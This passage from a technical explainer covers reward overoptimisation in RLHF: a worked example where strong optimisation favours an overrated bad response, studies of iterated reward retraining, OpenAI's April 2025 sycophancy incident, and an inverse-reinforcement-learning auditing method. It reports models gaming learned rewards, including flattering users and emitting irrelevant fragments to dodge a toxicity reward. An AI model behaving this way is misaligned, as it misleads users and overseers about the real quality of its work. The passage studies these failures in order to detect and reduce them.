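Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, π₀(y) is the original model's probability of producing y, and π(y) is that probability after training. A smaller λ lets the assistant move further from the original model. The best policy under this formula gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ).

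In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give a good, fair or bad response, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% of giving each. The reward model mostly tracks quality but overrates a superficial feature that only the bad response has, so it scores the three responses 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

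| Strength of optimisation | Good, fair, bad responses | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

During training, true quality rises and then falls. Training at first mostly replaces fair responses with good ones, but later it replaces good responses with rare bad ones. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that would miss the decline.

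This pattern is called overoptimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger, and the problem persists across several training methods. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward is not always harmful to optimise, since a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The danger comes from errors that favour the responses optimisation finds.

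*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the effect on medical questions of a kind the model had not trained on. The reward was a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, so the result isn't direct evidence about rewards learned from comparisons. The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the score that training was maximising climbed to 72%.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the assistant's latest responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best approach trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. Repeatedly collecting comparisons is similar to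 He and Dragan's proposal for robots, since both gather evidence where the current reward is likely to be wrong. It depends on raters noticing what is wrong with the new responses.

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update's changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

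A thumbs-up is usually reasonable evidence that a response was useful, but people also approve of flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have contributed to the incident. The incident supports the idea that an assumption about what people value can pass ordinary tests and still fail under training, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

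It can be hard to tell from an assistant's behaviour whether the reward or the policy was wrong. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained with RLHF, as a case of goal misgeneralization because it gave informative answers even when they were harmful. Ruling out a faulty reward would require checking how the reward model scored those answers.

### Inferring what a language model is optimising

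Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply IRL to language models. They treat a model's responses as demonstrations and infer a posterior over the rewards that could explain them. An auditor could use this posterior to estimate what training has taught a model to pursue, and how uncertain that estimate is.

To test the method on models with a known objective, the researchers trained a copy of each of several small models to avoid toxic language, using an automated toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained copy with one from the original. They inferred a reward linear in the model's internal features, assuming that the trained copy's continuation was noisily preferred. They split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

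The inferred reward favoured the trained copy's continuation about 75% of the time with the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and 77% with the 8-billion-parameter version. On a second task, where the true reward was helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both sizes.

The posterior was more uncertain about responses that were less like the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is what an IRD robot needs when it meets lava, but the correlation is partly built into the method. Bou and colleagues scale each feature so that its training average is 0, and the variance of the reward for a response is

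Var(R) = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …

where σ measures the uncertainty about each weight. Any response with features far from 0 therefore gets a high variance, whether or not the inferred reward is wrong about it.

A harder test added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. A response to a prompt with these keywords had higher posterior variance than a response to a prompt without them 86 to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier that used only the responses did little better than chance, so the posterior's uncertainty reflected information that was not in the responses themselves.

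The method could still be overconfident in a case like the flooded path, because the formula above treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent. If grass and wet ground always occur together, the evidence determines only the sum of their weights, so the difference between them should stay as uncertain as it was at the start. But this kind of approximation becomes confident about each weight separately, and therefore about their difference. Bou and colleagues take a shrinking posterior as evidence that they have reduced partial identifiability. In their own comparison, five rounds gave a much narrower posterior than one round, but accuracy on pairs was slightly lower, at 75.2% compared with 76.0%.

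The last test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the posterior from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments, such as "Edit. And", that had nothing to do with the prompt. As in the HalfCheetah experiment, training on the reward exposed a fault that was hard to see otherwise. All of this training used the posterior's average reward, which ignores the measured uncertainty. Planning for the worse of the plausible rewards, as an IRD robot does, might have kept the model from writing fragments, since it had no evidence that anyone wanted them.
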